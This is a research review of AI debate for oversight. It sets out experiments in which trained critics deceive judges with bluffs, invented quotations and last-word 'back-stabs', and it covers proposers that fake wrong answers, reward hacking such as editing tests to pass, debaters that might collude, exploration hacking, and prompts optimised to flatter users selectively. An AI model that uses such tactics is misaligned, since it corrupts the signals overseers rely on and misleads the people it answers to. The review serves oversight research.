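Kenton and colleagues see the main benefit of debate as preventing a model from learning bad behaviour through mistakes in its reward. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can pass a test by changing it. If the judge misses this and rewards the agent, it may learn more generally that it can use any means to reach a goal. If a critic reports the change, the judge doesn't reward it.

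In some runs, the proposer was instructed to disguise a wrong answer as a sincere one. Early in training, it mostly obeyed, often clumsily. In one solution, it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In another, it tried to find the smallest whole number that satisfied a set of conditions, showed that all its attempts had failed, and then gave 1,024 as the answer without explanation. The correct answer was 4,096, and the judge ruled against the proposer.

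The proposer gradually stopped following its instructions during training, and by the late stages it simply tried to solve the problem. Accuracy started much lower than in ordinary runs but recovered to about the same peak, both with and without a critic. As in the main experiment, the judge stayed more reliable when there was a critic.

Kenton and colleagues think the proposer solved the problem because that was the easier way to win. It has to hide the error convincingly to win with a wrong answer, but can explain a correct one honestly and still win. Following the instruction to be wrong therefore lowered the proposer's reward, and training removes behaviour that lowers reward.

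The critic's results fit the same explanation. In runs with a weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well, by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Defending a wrong solution lowers the critic's reward because it helps the proposer, while attacking a correct one can raise it. At the start, the critic often conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. Later it invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training did not correct this. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in debates without instructions to mislead.

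These runs provide little evidence about a model that has acquired its own goal. An instruction is easy to unlearn because the model already knows how to solve problems honestly and sometimes does so anyway, so training can reinforce that behavior. If a model deliberately never tried the honest strategy, training would have no honest behavior to reinforce. Buhl and colleagues worry about this problem, called exploration hacking. Two misaligned copies might also collude to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides are trying to win, and they rely on starting with models that do not yet collude. They call their own test relatively mild.

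### How much weight the results can bear

All these results come from one kind of mathematics problem, whose final answer a program can check. A persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to expose when the question is whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is fair. The accuracy figures also count correct answers reached by faulty reasoning as successes. For tasks without an answer key, the researchers suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, not involved in the training, in place of the key.

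The judge and the debaters also came from the same model family and had similar training. People supervising a much more capable system would lack that advantage, or would at least have different weaknesses. The setup is closer to having each generation of models judge the next.

The baseline had three training runs, which differed only in their random seed. The four debate runs also differed in their settings. Three used different limits on critique length, and one used different instructions. Kenton and colleagues pooled the four because they behaved similarly and varied about as much as the baseline runs did. RLVR had only one run, so there is no way to tell how typical its peak was.

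The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability from the pooled results that debate's peak accuracy was higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. If a model attempted 100 problems eight times each and got about 75% right, the standard error would be about 1.5 points if all 800 attempts were independent. If the model always either solved or failed a given problem, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.3 points. The true figure lies between the two, and comparing the methods on the same problems removes part of the uncertainty. Pooling the runs also does not account for the chance that another set of runs would give a different result.

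Choosing each run's peak accuracy may have slightly favored debate. Measured accuracy fluctuates, so a run's highest value is usually partly luck. A debate run that stays near its best level for most of training has more chances to produce a lucky high than a baseline run that passes its best level quickly.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a bigger complication. The researchers made it four times smaller for debate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak, and reward hacking may have been delayed partly because the proposer changed more slowly. Slower training would not obviously explain why the peak was higher, or why the proposer leveled off instead of declining. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of updates to the solutions would show how much of the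 stability comes from the critic.

Debate also needs more training steps, an extra speech in every game, and more complicated software. Even so, it levelled off about 2.6 points below the answer checker, and Kenton and colleagues cannot yet explain why.

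## How trained critics exploit the judge, and what restrains them

A critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the proposer is wrong, whether or not that is true. In the 2026 training experiments, critics learned to do this both by finding real errors and by making alarming but baseless accusations.

### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller training experiment at about the same time as Kenton and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, as both proposer and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or the original Qwen model, which started out as capable as the debaters.

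The study compared a two-turn debate, with a proposal and a critique, to a four-turn debate that added a reply from the proposer and a final speech from the critic. The lower baseline was a proposer trained on the judge's verdict with no critic, and the upper baseline was a proposer trained with an answer checker.

Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each. For each question, the algorithm subtracted the average proposer reward from each of the eight proposer rewards to get its advantage, and did the same separately for the critic rewards.

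Averaging rewards separately for each role matters when one role wins most of the time. Suppose two proposals earn 0.25 and 0.05, so their critics earn 0.75 and 0.95. The average of all four rewards is 0.50, so both proposals look bad by comparison. The average for the proposals alone is 0.15, which gives the better one an advantage of +0.10 and the worse one −0.10.

This method gives critics a noisier signal. Each of a question's eight critics replies to a different solution, so a critic can score above average just because it drew a bad one. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by comparing several critiques of the same solution.

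A step cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. Four set-ups repeated three times each would cost $3,000.

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended between the two reference lines, as Wells and colleagues had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could classify the solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

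Meanwhile, in the four-turn runs with Llama, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge's agreement also fell, but more slowly and by less.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, calling it incomplete or short of the standard for a proof, without finding a mistake. Wells and colleagues call this a spurious critique. In four-turn debates, the critic also learned a tactic they call a back-stab. It opened by saying that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to answer, then declared the solution wrong in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

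The accuracy results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems already, and think this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reason within the limit. That would not explain why debate did better than the judge alone with Llama, since both had the same limit. The finding about the critic's behaviour is firmer, because it appeared with both judges and Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with other models and harder problems.

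### How answers improve while the judge gets worse

A proposer can get better at mathematics even as the judge rejects more of its correct answers. The proposer learns from differences in reward among its own answers to the same question, and a critic that lowers all of those rewards by a similar amount leaves the differences mostly intact.

The invented scores below are for two answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong.

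| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average | Advantage of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic turns harsh | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Harsh critic, order kept | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Harsh critic, order flipped | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the judge rejects the correct answer three times out of four, but training still makes that answer more likely, though more slowly because the signal is half as strong. In the third row, training favours the wrong answer. This could happen if the critic does best against solutions that show every step, because it can attack each step, and the wrong answer comes with a brief, confident solution that leaves the critic nothing to quote. The proposer's average reward is 0.15 in both rows, so a developer watching the win rate could not tell the useful critic from the harmful one.

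Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the general condition for training with rewards of 0 or 1. They define

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When J is positive, its size mainly affects the speed of learning. Late in training, the remaining share of wrong answers is roughly proportional to 1/(J × number of updates), provided the judge sometimes rejects correct answers. If the rate of those rejections stays fixed, halving J doubles the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when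 J was negative.

A harsh critic can even improve the judge's score by this measure. Suppose a judge without a critic accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J is 0.35. If a critic cuts these rates to 60% and 10%, J rises to 0.50, even though the judge now rejects 40% of correct answers instead of 5%.

This tolerance has limits, because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the proposer almost nothing to compare. If the judge accepts 5% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, J is still positive. But in a group of eight answers, four of them correct, it rejects all eight 78% of the time, which provides no training signal.

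An average can also hide an exploitable error. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct answers, 10% of most wrong answers, and 95% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of wrong answers. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is about 0.69, which looks safe. But the rare kind earns more reward on average than correct answers do, so training will make it more common. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make both systematic errors like this one and random ones, and that the error rates may drift as the model changes. With a co-trained critic, the rates are almost certain to drift because the critic is learning to change them.

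### Word limits

Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's speeches. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and was soon winning on almost every problem, because the judge favoured whoever wrote more. In their blog post, they report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

Wells and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising under similarly heavy criticism. Their token cap may have kept the critic from overwhelming the judge completely, or the runs may have been too short for a collapse to develop. One would expect the collapse if the judge rejected right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

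Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. Training stayed stable at all three limits. At 150 words the critic grew more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes came to dominate, but this did not harm the proposer's accuracy.

The limit changed how much the critic wrote more than how it argued. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of its critiques named steps that the proposer had skipped. Others objected to the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. These objections seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but one or two votes were enough to earn some reward. The blog post describes critiques in capital letters that demanded a ruling against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

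Wells and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the instructions mattered so little. They regard instructions as part of the starting point of training, while the order of speeches and the reward rule determine where training leads. They suspect that the starting point may stop affecting the result after enough training. Kenton and colleagues' result with two sets of critic instructions is consistent with this, though they trained on only one kind of problem.

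A trained critic also shifts the judge's usual error from false acceptance to false rejection. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and format. A developer who tuned a judge on such debates, perhaps by telling it to lean towards rejection, would leave it poorly prepared for a trained critic.

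A 150-word limit prevents critics from fully explaining some errors, even when the judge needs the explanation. This may not matter much for short mathematics problems, but it would matter more for critiques of long research projects, where the flaw may lie in how several reasonable decisions fit together. A limit tuned to one judge may also need retuning for another.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

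A word limit restrains the critic directly. Another restraint is to let the proposer reply, which Kenton and colleagues found mattered most when the judge was weak. They weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it had little chance of solving a problem itself.

This judge was most reliable, and the proposer most accurate, when training used a proposal, critique and rebuttal. Both measures were lower with a proposal and critique, and lowest with the proposal alone. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the full-strength judge with a critique but no rebuttal.

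However, the handicapped judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the full-strength judge's and declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This agrees with the analysis of J, where a weak but steady signal only slows learning, while a signal that keeps shrinking eventually stops it.

When the proposer could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were almost all about copying errors. When the proposer could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than in debates without a reply. One likely reason is that the proposer can easily expose an invented quotation by pointing to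 its own solution, which the judge can read.

### Paying the critic to be right

Neither restraint changes the critic's incentive. Wells and colleagues propose changing it by heavily penalizing the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

If critics are penalized for spurious objections, someone has to decide whether the proposer has shown an objection to be spurious. In training, that would be the same judge the critic has learned to fool. Suppose a critic gains 0.5 if its objection succeeds and loses 2 if the judge rules it spurious. It then gains on average only from objections with more than an 80% chance of success. A critic with a true but subtle point that the judge would accept 70% of the time will keep quiet, while a bluff that works 90% of the time still gains 0.25 on average. The penalty therefore selects for objections the judge finds convincing, whether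 or not they are valid.

If the proposer gains what the critic loses when a critique is judged spurious, it has a reason to call every critique spurious. If it doesn't, the rewards no longer add up to a constant, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warned in 2019 that debaters then have an incentive to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. The critic could settle into making mild critiques that the proposer doesn't challenge.

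Using the answer key to reward the critic would avoid relying on the judge to define honesty. This may not be enough, because the critic learned only slowly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict. To earn that reward, it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The researchers think learning to persuade a judge of the truth is much harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. If so, an honest critic would be at a disadvantage in training even with a perfect reward for honesty, and no developer would have such a reward on the tasks that need debate.

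Another approach is to make criticism harder by requiring the critic to give its own answer. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested this in an updated version of the 2018 digit game. The judge sees four of an image's 36 squares. The proposer names what the image shows, and the two players choose which squares to reveal. A search program picks the moves, and the judge trains on the games so it can adapt to how the players choose evidence. The figures below are for games with handwritten digits in which each player reveals two squares and the judge sees only the squares.

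| When the critic names an answer | Judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Straight after the proposer | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| After all the squares are visible | 87.8% | 88.1% |

A critic with no answer of its own can make the judge too doubtful, so one rule requires the critic to name an answer. When the critic had to do this straight away, the judge did slightly worse than it would on randomly chosen squares (60.6%). If the proposer's answer is strong, the critic's best choice is to name the same one. The payoff is the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so matching answers make it zero whatever happens next, and neither player has any reason to reveal useful squares. Making the critic wait until the end to name its answer fixes this problem, but in this test that version still did worse than letting the critic attack without naming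 one.

The same experiment gives some evidence of what a critic does for an untrained judge. As a lone consultant searched harder for persuasive squares, accuracy fell on all six versions of the image sets, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. With a critic, it hardly changed. But debate never did more than 2.9% better than a consultant that revealed squares at random, so the critic prevented the harm from harder searching but otherwise added little accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' results are similar, with a large gain in stability and a small gain in peak accuracy, though a game with image squares is very different from an argument about mathematics.

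### Changing the order and the rules of speech

The back-stab depends on the critic having the last word, so Wells and colleagues suggest making the final statements simultaneous. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters with simultaneous speeches in both rounds in 2024.

Simultaneous speeches would not stop a back-stab, however. A critic can agree in its first speech and attack only in the final round, while the proposer is still defending a solution that nobody has criticised. By the time the proposer sees the attack, it is too late to respond. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater, notes in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that speaking at once removes the advantage of having seen the other side's speech, but both sides may still save their arguments for the end.

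The post recommends borrowing rules from American policy debate, a school and college competition. There, speakers may not introduce new arguments in the last four speeches, and judges know to ignore any that appear. The side defending the proposal also speaks last. Under these rules, a critic that began by agreeing would have no arguments left to make. Elasky suggests a version for AI debaters in which every argument must come in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new.

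The judge would have to enforce such a rule, and even people often disagree about whether an argument is new or develops an old one. A debater could learn to present a new charge as a response. The rule would also exclude real errors that an honest critic notices late.

Another proposal in the same comments, which goes back to Barnes and Christiano in 2020, lets either debater give up a little reward for another round. A proposer will give up 0.05 if the extra round would raise its expected reward from 0.2 to 0.7 by exposing a false charge, but not if the charge is true and a reply would gain nothing. This makes holding back an argument less useful, since the opponent can always give up some reward to answer it. The proposal works only if the judge finds a true reply more convincing than a false one, and it makes the length of a debate, and so the cost of training, hard to predict.

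Another former debating champion, David Africa, noted in the discussion that human debaters learn to speak very fast and to misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Decades of rules have not prevented this. Africa also worried that extra roles and rules could weaken the benefits of self-play and make a protocol harder to analyse.

Leaving the critic untrained would remove its incentive to exploit the judge. This option is attractive because Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain in accuracy from optimising the critic with best-of-n. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and Wells and colleagues had not yet run the comparison.

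### Better judges and more of them

In Wells and colleagues' runs, a stronger judge slowed the critic's exploitation but didn't stop it. They now think developers may want to use their most capable models as judges anyway, since the latest models seem at least as trustworthy as earlier ones. But developers could be confident in the judge only on tasks where people can evaluate a debate's final claims and so check the judge's work. On other tasks, they would be relying on the model's good judgment to carry over.

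The same techniques can sway people. In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles meant to exploit a known bias: long-windedness, jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, in which an early claim colours how people read later evidence. They applied each style to both the correct and the incorrect side. Across all four, people's verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the technique, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The separate effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

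Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so these debates were not typical. But that selection resembles what training does, and the result suggests that rhetoric that works on AI judges can also work on people.

If one judge has a weakness, several different judges might not share it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by a judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models and found that the make-up of the jury mattered more than its size. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, minority judges who had been given a true belief abandoned it 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those given a false belief. In juries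 drawn from several models, minority judges abandoned true beliefs less often than false ones, at 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. Forcing three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another, and found that together they gave about as much information as two independent votes. Nine independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would produce a correct majority 98% of the time, but two would be no better than one, because they have no majority when they disagree. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that judge whether answers are correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a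 third of the cost.

Training would probably make this worse, because it rewards a debater for finding arguments that fool most of the judges at once. These studies only measure how often judges err together on ordinary questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, and that Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst cases crucial. A jury could still help if it made arguments that fool most judges much rarer, since a model has to happen to produce an argument before training can reinforce it.

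*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to design a protocol that works despite the judge's errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which. The protocol lets the critic tamper with some of the judgments, so the proposer needs an argument that holds up wherever the errors fall. This would rule out many long chains of reasoning in which a single wrong judgment changes the conclusion. The assumed error rate applies to a given set of questions, but debaters have some control over which questions reach the judge. A judge who errs on one question in a thousand may err far more often on the ones that a trained debater chooses to raise.

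## What inference-time search reproduces of self-play training

By varying word limits, penalties and speaking rules, a developer can create many more versions of debate than anyone could feasibly train. Experiments that don't update the model's weights could rule out some of these versions before training, but only if they reproduce the parts of training that determine whether a version works.

### Three ways to imitate a training run

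Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters, sort inference-only experiments by how much of training they imitate. The simplest kind runs ordinary debates and measures how closely the rewards follow the truth, as Elasky and colleagues did. This describes only the start of training, but it can show which way the first updates will push the debaters.

In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a smaller β lets the model move further from the original. When 1/β is near 0, a small increase in 1/β changes accuracy on a question by the size of the increase multiplied by the covariance between reward and correctness. Suppose half the answers are correct, and correct answers receive 0.2 more reward than wrong ones. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05, so raising 1/β from 0 to 1 should lift accuracy from 50% to about 55%.

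A developer can look further ahead by sampling many outputs and favouring those with high rewards, using best-of-n or exponential reweighting. Wells and colleagues point out that this reveals only behaviour that the starting model produces fairly often. The estimates also become noisy when the best-rewarded behaviour is rare.

Inference-time search can also imitate learning. One method is in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model reads its earlier attempts and their rewards, then tries again. Another is to have a separate model rewrite the debaters' instructions. Wells and colleagues tried the in-context method and saw debaters reason openly about how to persuade the judge. This seemed unlike the behaviour reinforcement learning would produce, so they concentrated on training instead.

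These methods can give very different forecasts for the same protocol. In the invented example below, half the answers to each question are correct and score 0.6. Nearly all the wrong answers score 0.4, but one answer in 10,000 is wrong and uses a trick to get a perfect 1.0. The table shows how the ideal trained policy changes as 1/β grows.

| 1/β | Correct answers | Ordinary wrong answers | Answers with the trick |
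|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| 20 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 30 | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% |

A long enough training run could end up in the bottom row, even though measurements at the starting point look safe. At that point, correct answers earn 0.2 more than wrong ones. Best-of-20 looks even safer, with an accuracy of about 99.8%, because it can select the trick at most 0.2% of the time. Even a pool of 50 sampled answers would contain the trick on only one question in 200.

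In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues write that rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts they measured, but that this result is not evidence against using rebuttals in training.

### Whether search has to succeed first

Arcadia Alignment goes further and considers a positive best-of-n result necessary, though not sufficient, for training to work with a given protocol and task. Its researchers expect the objection that best-of-n uses only about as many samples as one step of reinforcement learning, and nobody trains for one step. They reply that a single training step barely changes the model, while best-of-n acts on the outputs directly. As evidence that best-of-n has a strong effect, they report that it shifted the win rate by more than 20 points and caused over-optimisation when there was no critic.

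Both observations show that best-of-n is strong enough to reveal an effect on the proposer, but not that a protocol that fails under search will also fail in training. Testing that would require running both search and training on several protocols. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its measure with full training runs.

Until then, it makes sense to treat harm differently from no effect. If light selection makes answers less accurate, the reward already tends to favor wrong answers on those questions. Training would start by following that reward, and later updates would have to reverse the loss of accuracy, so a developer has good reason to drop the protocol. If selection makes no difference, the protocol may still help once training has changed the proposer.

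Arcadia Alignment expects the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the level of accuracy. Best-of-n might reach its limit partway along a curve that training continues to follow. Gao and colleagues found roughly such a shared curve, but for one model and a fixed reward. In a debate, a 60% win rate against a harsh critic doesn't mean the same as 60% against a mild one, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the comparison is harder with two players.

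Arcadia Alignment's main experiment also limits the claim because it left out questions that the model failed in all eight trial attempts. Training on other questions can improve answers to these if the skill it teaches carries over. Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training improved the model's performance on problems it had not trained on, with no judge choosing among its answers. Search can't carry skills over in this way because it starts again with each new question.

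### Behaviour too rare to sample

Recent work on reinforcement learning with known answers offers some support for the idea that search must succeed first. These studies use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) measured it on three sets of factual questions. Trained models substantially outperformed the original models with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made it easier to elicit answers that the original model already gave, but rarely.

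If debate training works the same way, a large enough sample from the starting model should contain most of what training could reach. A pool of 50 may not be large enough. A model that is right once in 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of producing no correct answer in 50 attempts, and about an 8% chance in 256. Training in groups of eight would find a correct answer in only about 8% of groups, but it can return to the same question many times, and each success changes the model slightly.

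Training can go beyond this range if something helps the model succeed for the first time. When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used large samples to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gave the model a little guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement learning could strengthen the new reasoning. The resulting model improved pass@256 more consistently than one trained without guidance. A critic can't give this kind of guidance in the usual debate protocols, because the proposer writes its answer before the critic responds.

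Search can also outperform training, because training does not always preserve the correct answers that search finds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases in which training raises accuracy on the first attempt, but the trained model solves fewer distinct problems than the original when both get many attempts. It attributes this to the model settling on one approach to problems it could only sometimes solve. For example, if the original model is right 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include a correct answer 96% of the time, while a trained model that has settled on a wrong method may never find one.

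A developer concerned about judge exploitation needs to know about tricks that almost never appear in samples. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate, while cheating was still rare, how often a model would cheat on coding problems.

1. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on cheating solutions with no reasoning attached.
2. They had this copy solve problems with reasoning, and saved the first few words of each attempt.
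3. They gave those words to the model under study and counted how often it went on to cheat.
4. They scaled each success by the probability that the model would have written those opening words itself, relative to the copy's probability of writing them.

At the first checkpoint, a version of the model saved early in training, the method gave a cheating rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The method had searched for deliberate cheating, but much of the early cheating seemed accidental. At a later checkpoint, 35 of the 56 cheating solutions followed reasoning that contained no words like "exploit" or "bypass".

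The trend in the estimates was more useful, and from the early checkpoints it correctly separated the 6 cases in which cheating later became common from the 10 in which it did not. This was an easy test, because it mostly distinguished a model trained to cheat from models trained on something else. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For debate, the result suggests tracking known tricks during training, because an estimate made before training could be far too low.

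### Habits that spread between questions

Best-of-n selects a trick on one question at a time, whereas training can spread it to all of them. This difference grows with the number of questions. Suppose a trick works on any question and appears in one in 10,000 solutions. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment sampled 1,400 solutions, so it would have had about a 13% chance of containing the trick. The training runs by Wells and colleagues produced 51,200 solutions in 100 steps. Such a run would contain the trick about five times even if training didn't encourage it, and each successful use would make the trick more likely on all the other questions.

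Kenton and colleagues found signs that exploiting a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics. They repeated some of their training on a random fifth of the problems, with the other settings unchanged. With an answer checker as the reward, the model improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones, which is consistent with overfitting. With the judge alone as the reward, the gap between performance on training problems and new ones widened much less.

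Their explanation is that a judge tends to make the same errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on all questions. Search on a few dozen questions would show whether the judge can be fooled on those questions, but not how far training would spread the habit of fooling it to others.

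However, part of this result may come from the measure. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is 90% accurate on training problems and 70% accurate on new ones. An answer checker would show a gap of 0.20. The judge's average reward would be 0.76 on the training problems and 0.68 on the new ones, a gap of 0.08, even if the model had learned no tricks. The fake judge comments in the main experiment, which spread to almost every solution, are more direct evidence.

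How readily such habits spread seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models that had learned some ways of cheating on coding problems became more likely to use others. Qwen 3 models mostly did so only when researchers explicitly asked them to cheat. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen 3 model, so their runs may understate how far a trick would spread in another model family.

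*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports on reinforcement learning with two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The models learned a wide range of tricks and could sometimes find new ones in unfamiliar tasks, so the habits extended beyond a single question, though they still depended on context. The models did not become more generally misaligned.

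Rewriting the instructions can reveal habits of this kind without training, because the same instructions apply to every question. In the *GEPA* method, a model reads a sample of attempts, reflects on what went well or badly, and revises the instructions. Its developers argue that a model can learn more from written lessons than from the single-number rewards of reinforcement learning, which often needs thousands of attempts.

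*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) used GEPA to optimise prompts for three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. The optimised instructions explicitly told the model to check the user's history, then endorse the idea for users who had trusted AI advice and debunk it for those who had been sceptical. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were treating the two groups differently.

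A developer could apply this method to a critic and get a readable account of what persuades the judge. The account might be incomplete, because in two of the three tasks no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The instructions may also omit a trick that the model already uses without being told to. Reflection in context has similar uses. In 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge* showed that it could lead models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview to game their tasks with no change to their weights.

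### Two roles that change together

In nested best-of-n, the starting model writes all the solutions and replies before any selection begins. The proposer never writes a new solution to avoid the critic's best objections, so the critic never has to find fault with one. Search therefore reproduces one round of adaptation within a fixed set of solutions and replies.

Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching close to the original model, while reinforcement learning repeats the search at each step, starting from the model that the previous step produced. In their runs without a KL penalty, the divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

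A search can miss tactics such as the back-stab that Wells and colleagues saw, in which the critic first agrees and later attacks. Arcadia Alignment's critic could not use this tactic because it spoke only once and had instructions never to concede. A search over four-turn debates might have found the tactic, but only if the starting critic sometimes agreed first and attacked later.

Search also keeps the proposer and critic separate, which training may not. Choosing among more critiques does not make the proposer worse. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the roles shared both weights and training batches. Suppose that a better critic would raise the proposer's accuracy by one point, but that lost practice and interference between the roles would lower it by two. A prediction based on search would then be a one-point gain, when training would actually lower accuracy by one point.

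### Fixed and co-trained critics

Search and training results conflict most clearly on whether the critic needs to learn. In Arcadia Alignment's search, an ordinary critic was about as useful as an optimised one, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone.

A comparison from outside debate helps explain how a fixed critic can fail. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic with an external check instead of a persuadable judge. The critic names one likely flaw, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. If the check confirms the flaw, the critic earns 1 and the proposer earns 0. Otherwise, the proposer earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

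On programming tasks, the share of a fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the proposer learned to avoid them. The share stayed above 39% for a critic trained alongside the proposer. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the proposer's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one. These final scores differ by only about two of the benchmark's 164 problems, so the fall in the fixed critic's success rate is better evidence for co-training.

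On eight-sentence biographies, the average number of facts came out as follows.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Training with the fixed critic gave the proposer a slightly higher share of correct facts than training with the co-trained critic. But the proposer reached that share partly by writing less, and it gave fewer correct facts in total than before training, while training with the co-trained critic increased the total. Measuring only the share would have missed this difference.

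Wu and colleagues' results therefore support the view that a proposer can learn to get around a fixed critic. They don't show that a developer should train a critic against a judge, because the critic in the study could not gain by bluffing. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below its starting level. In debate, a co-trained critic can damage the reward in a similar way, as happened when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit.

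### Why the two findings might differ

Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic averaged across 50 critiques of each solution, while Kenton and colleagues' training procedure uses only one. Relying on a single critique adds noise, so the proposer learns mathematics more slowly and has more time to discover tricks.

The amount of optimization pressure could also explain the difference. A fixed critic may be good enough for the solutions the starting model writes and fail only after the proposer has adapted to it. Wu and colleagues saw this happen over several rounds, and Arcadia Alignment's search may have ended before that point.

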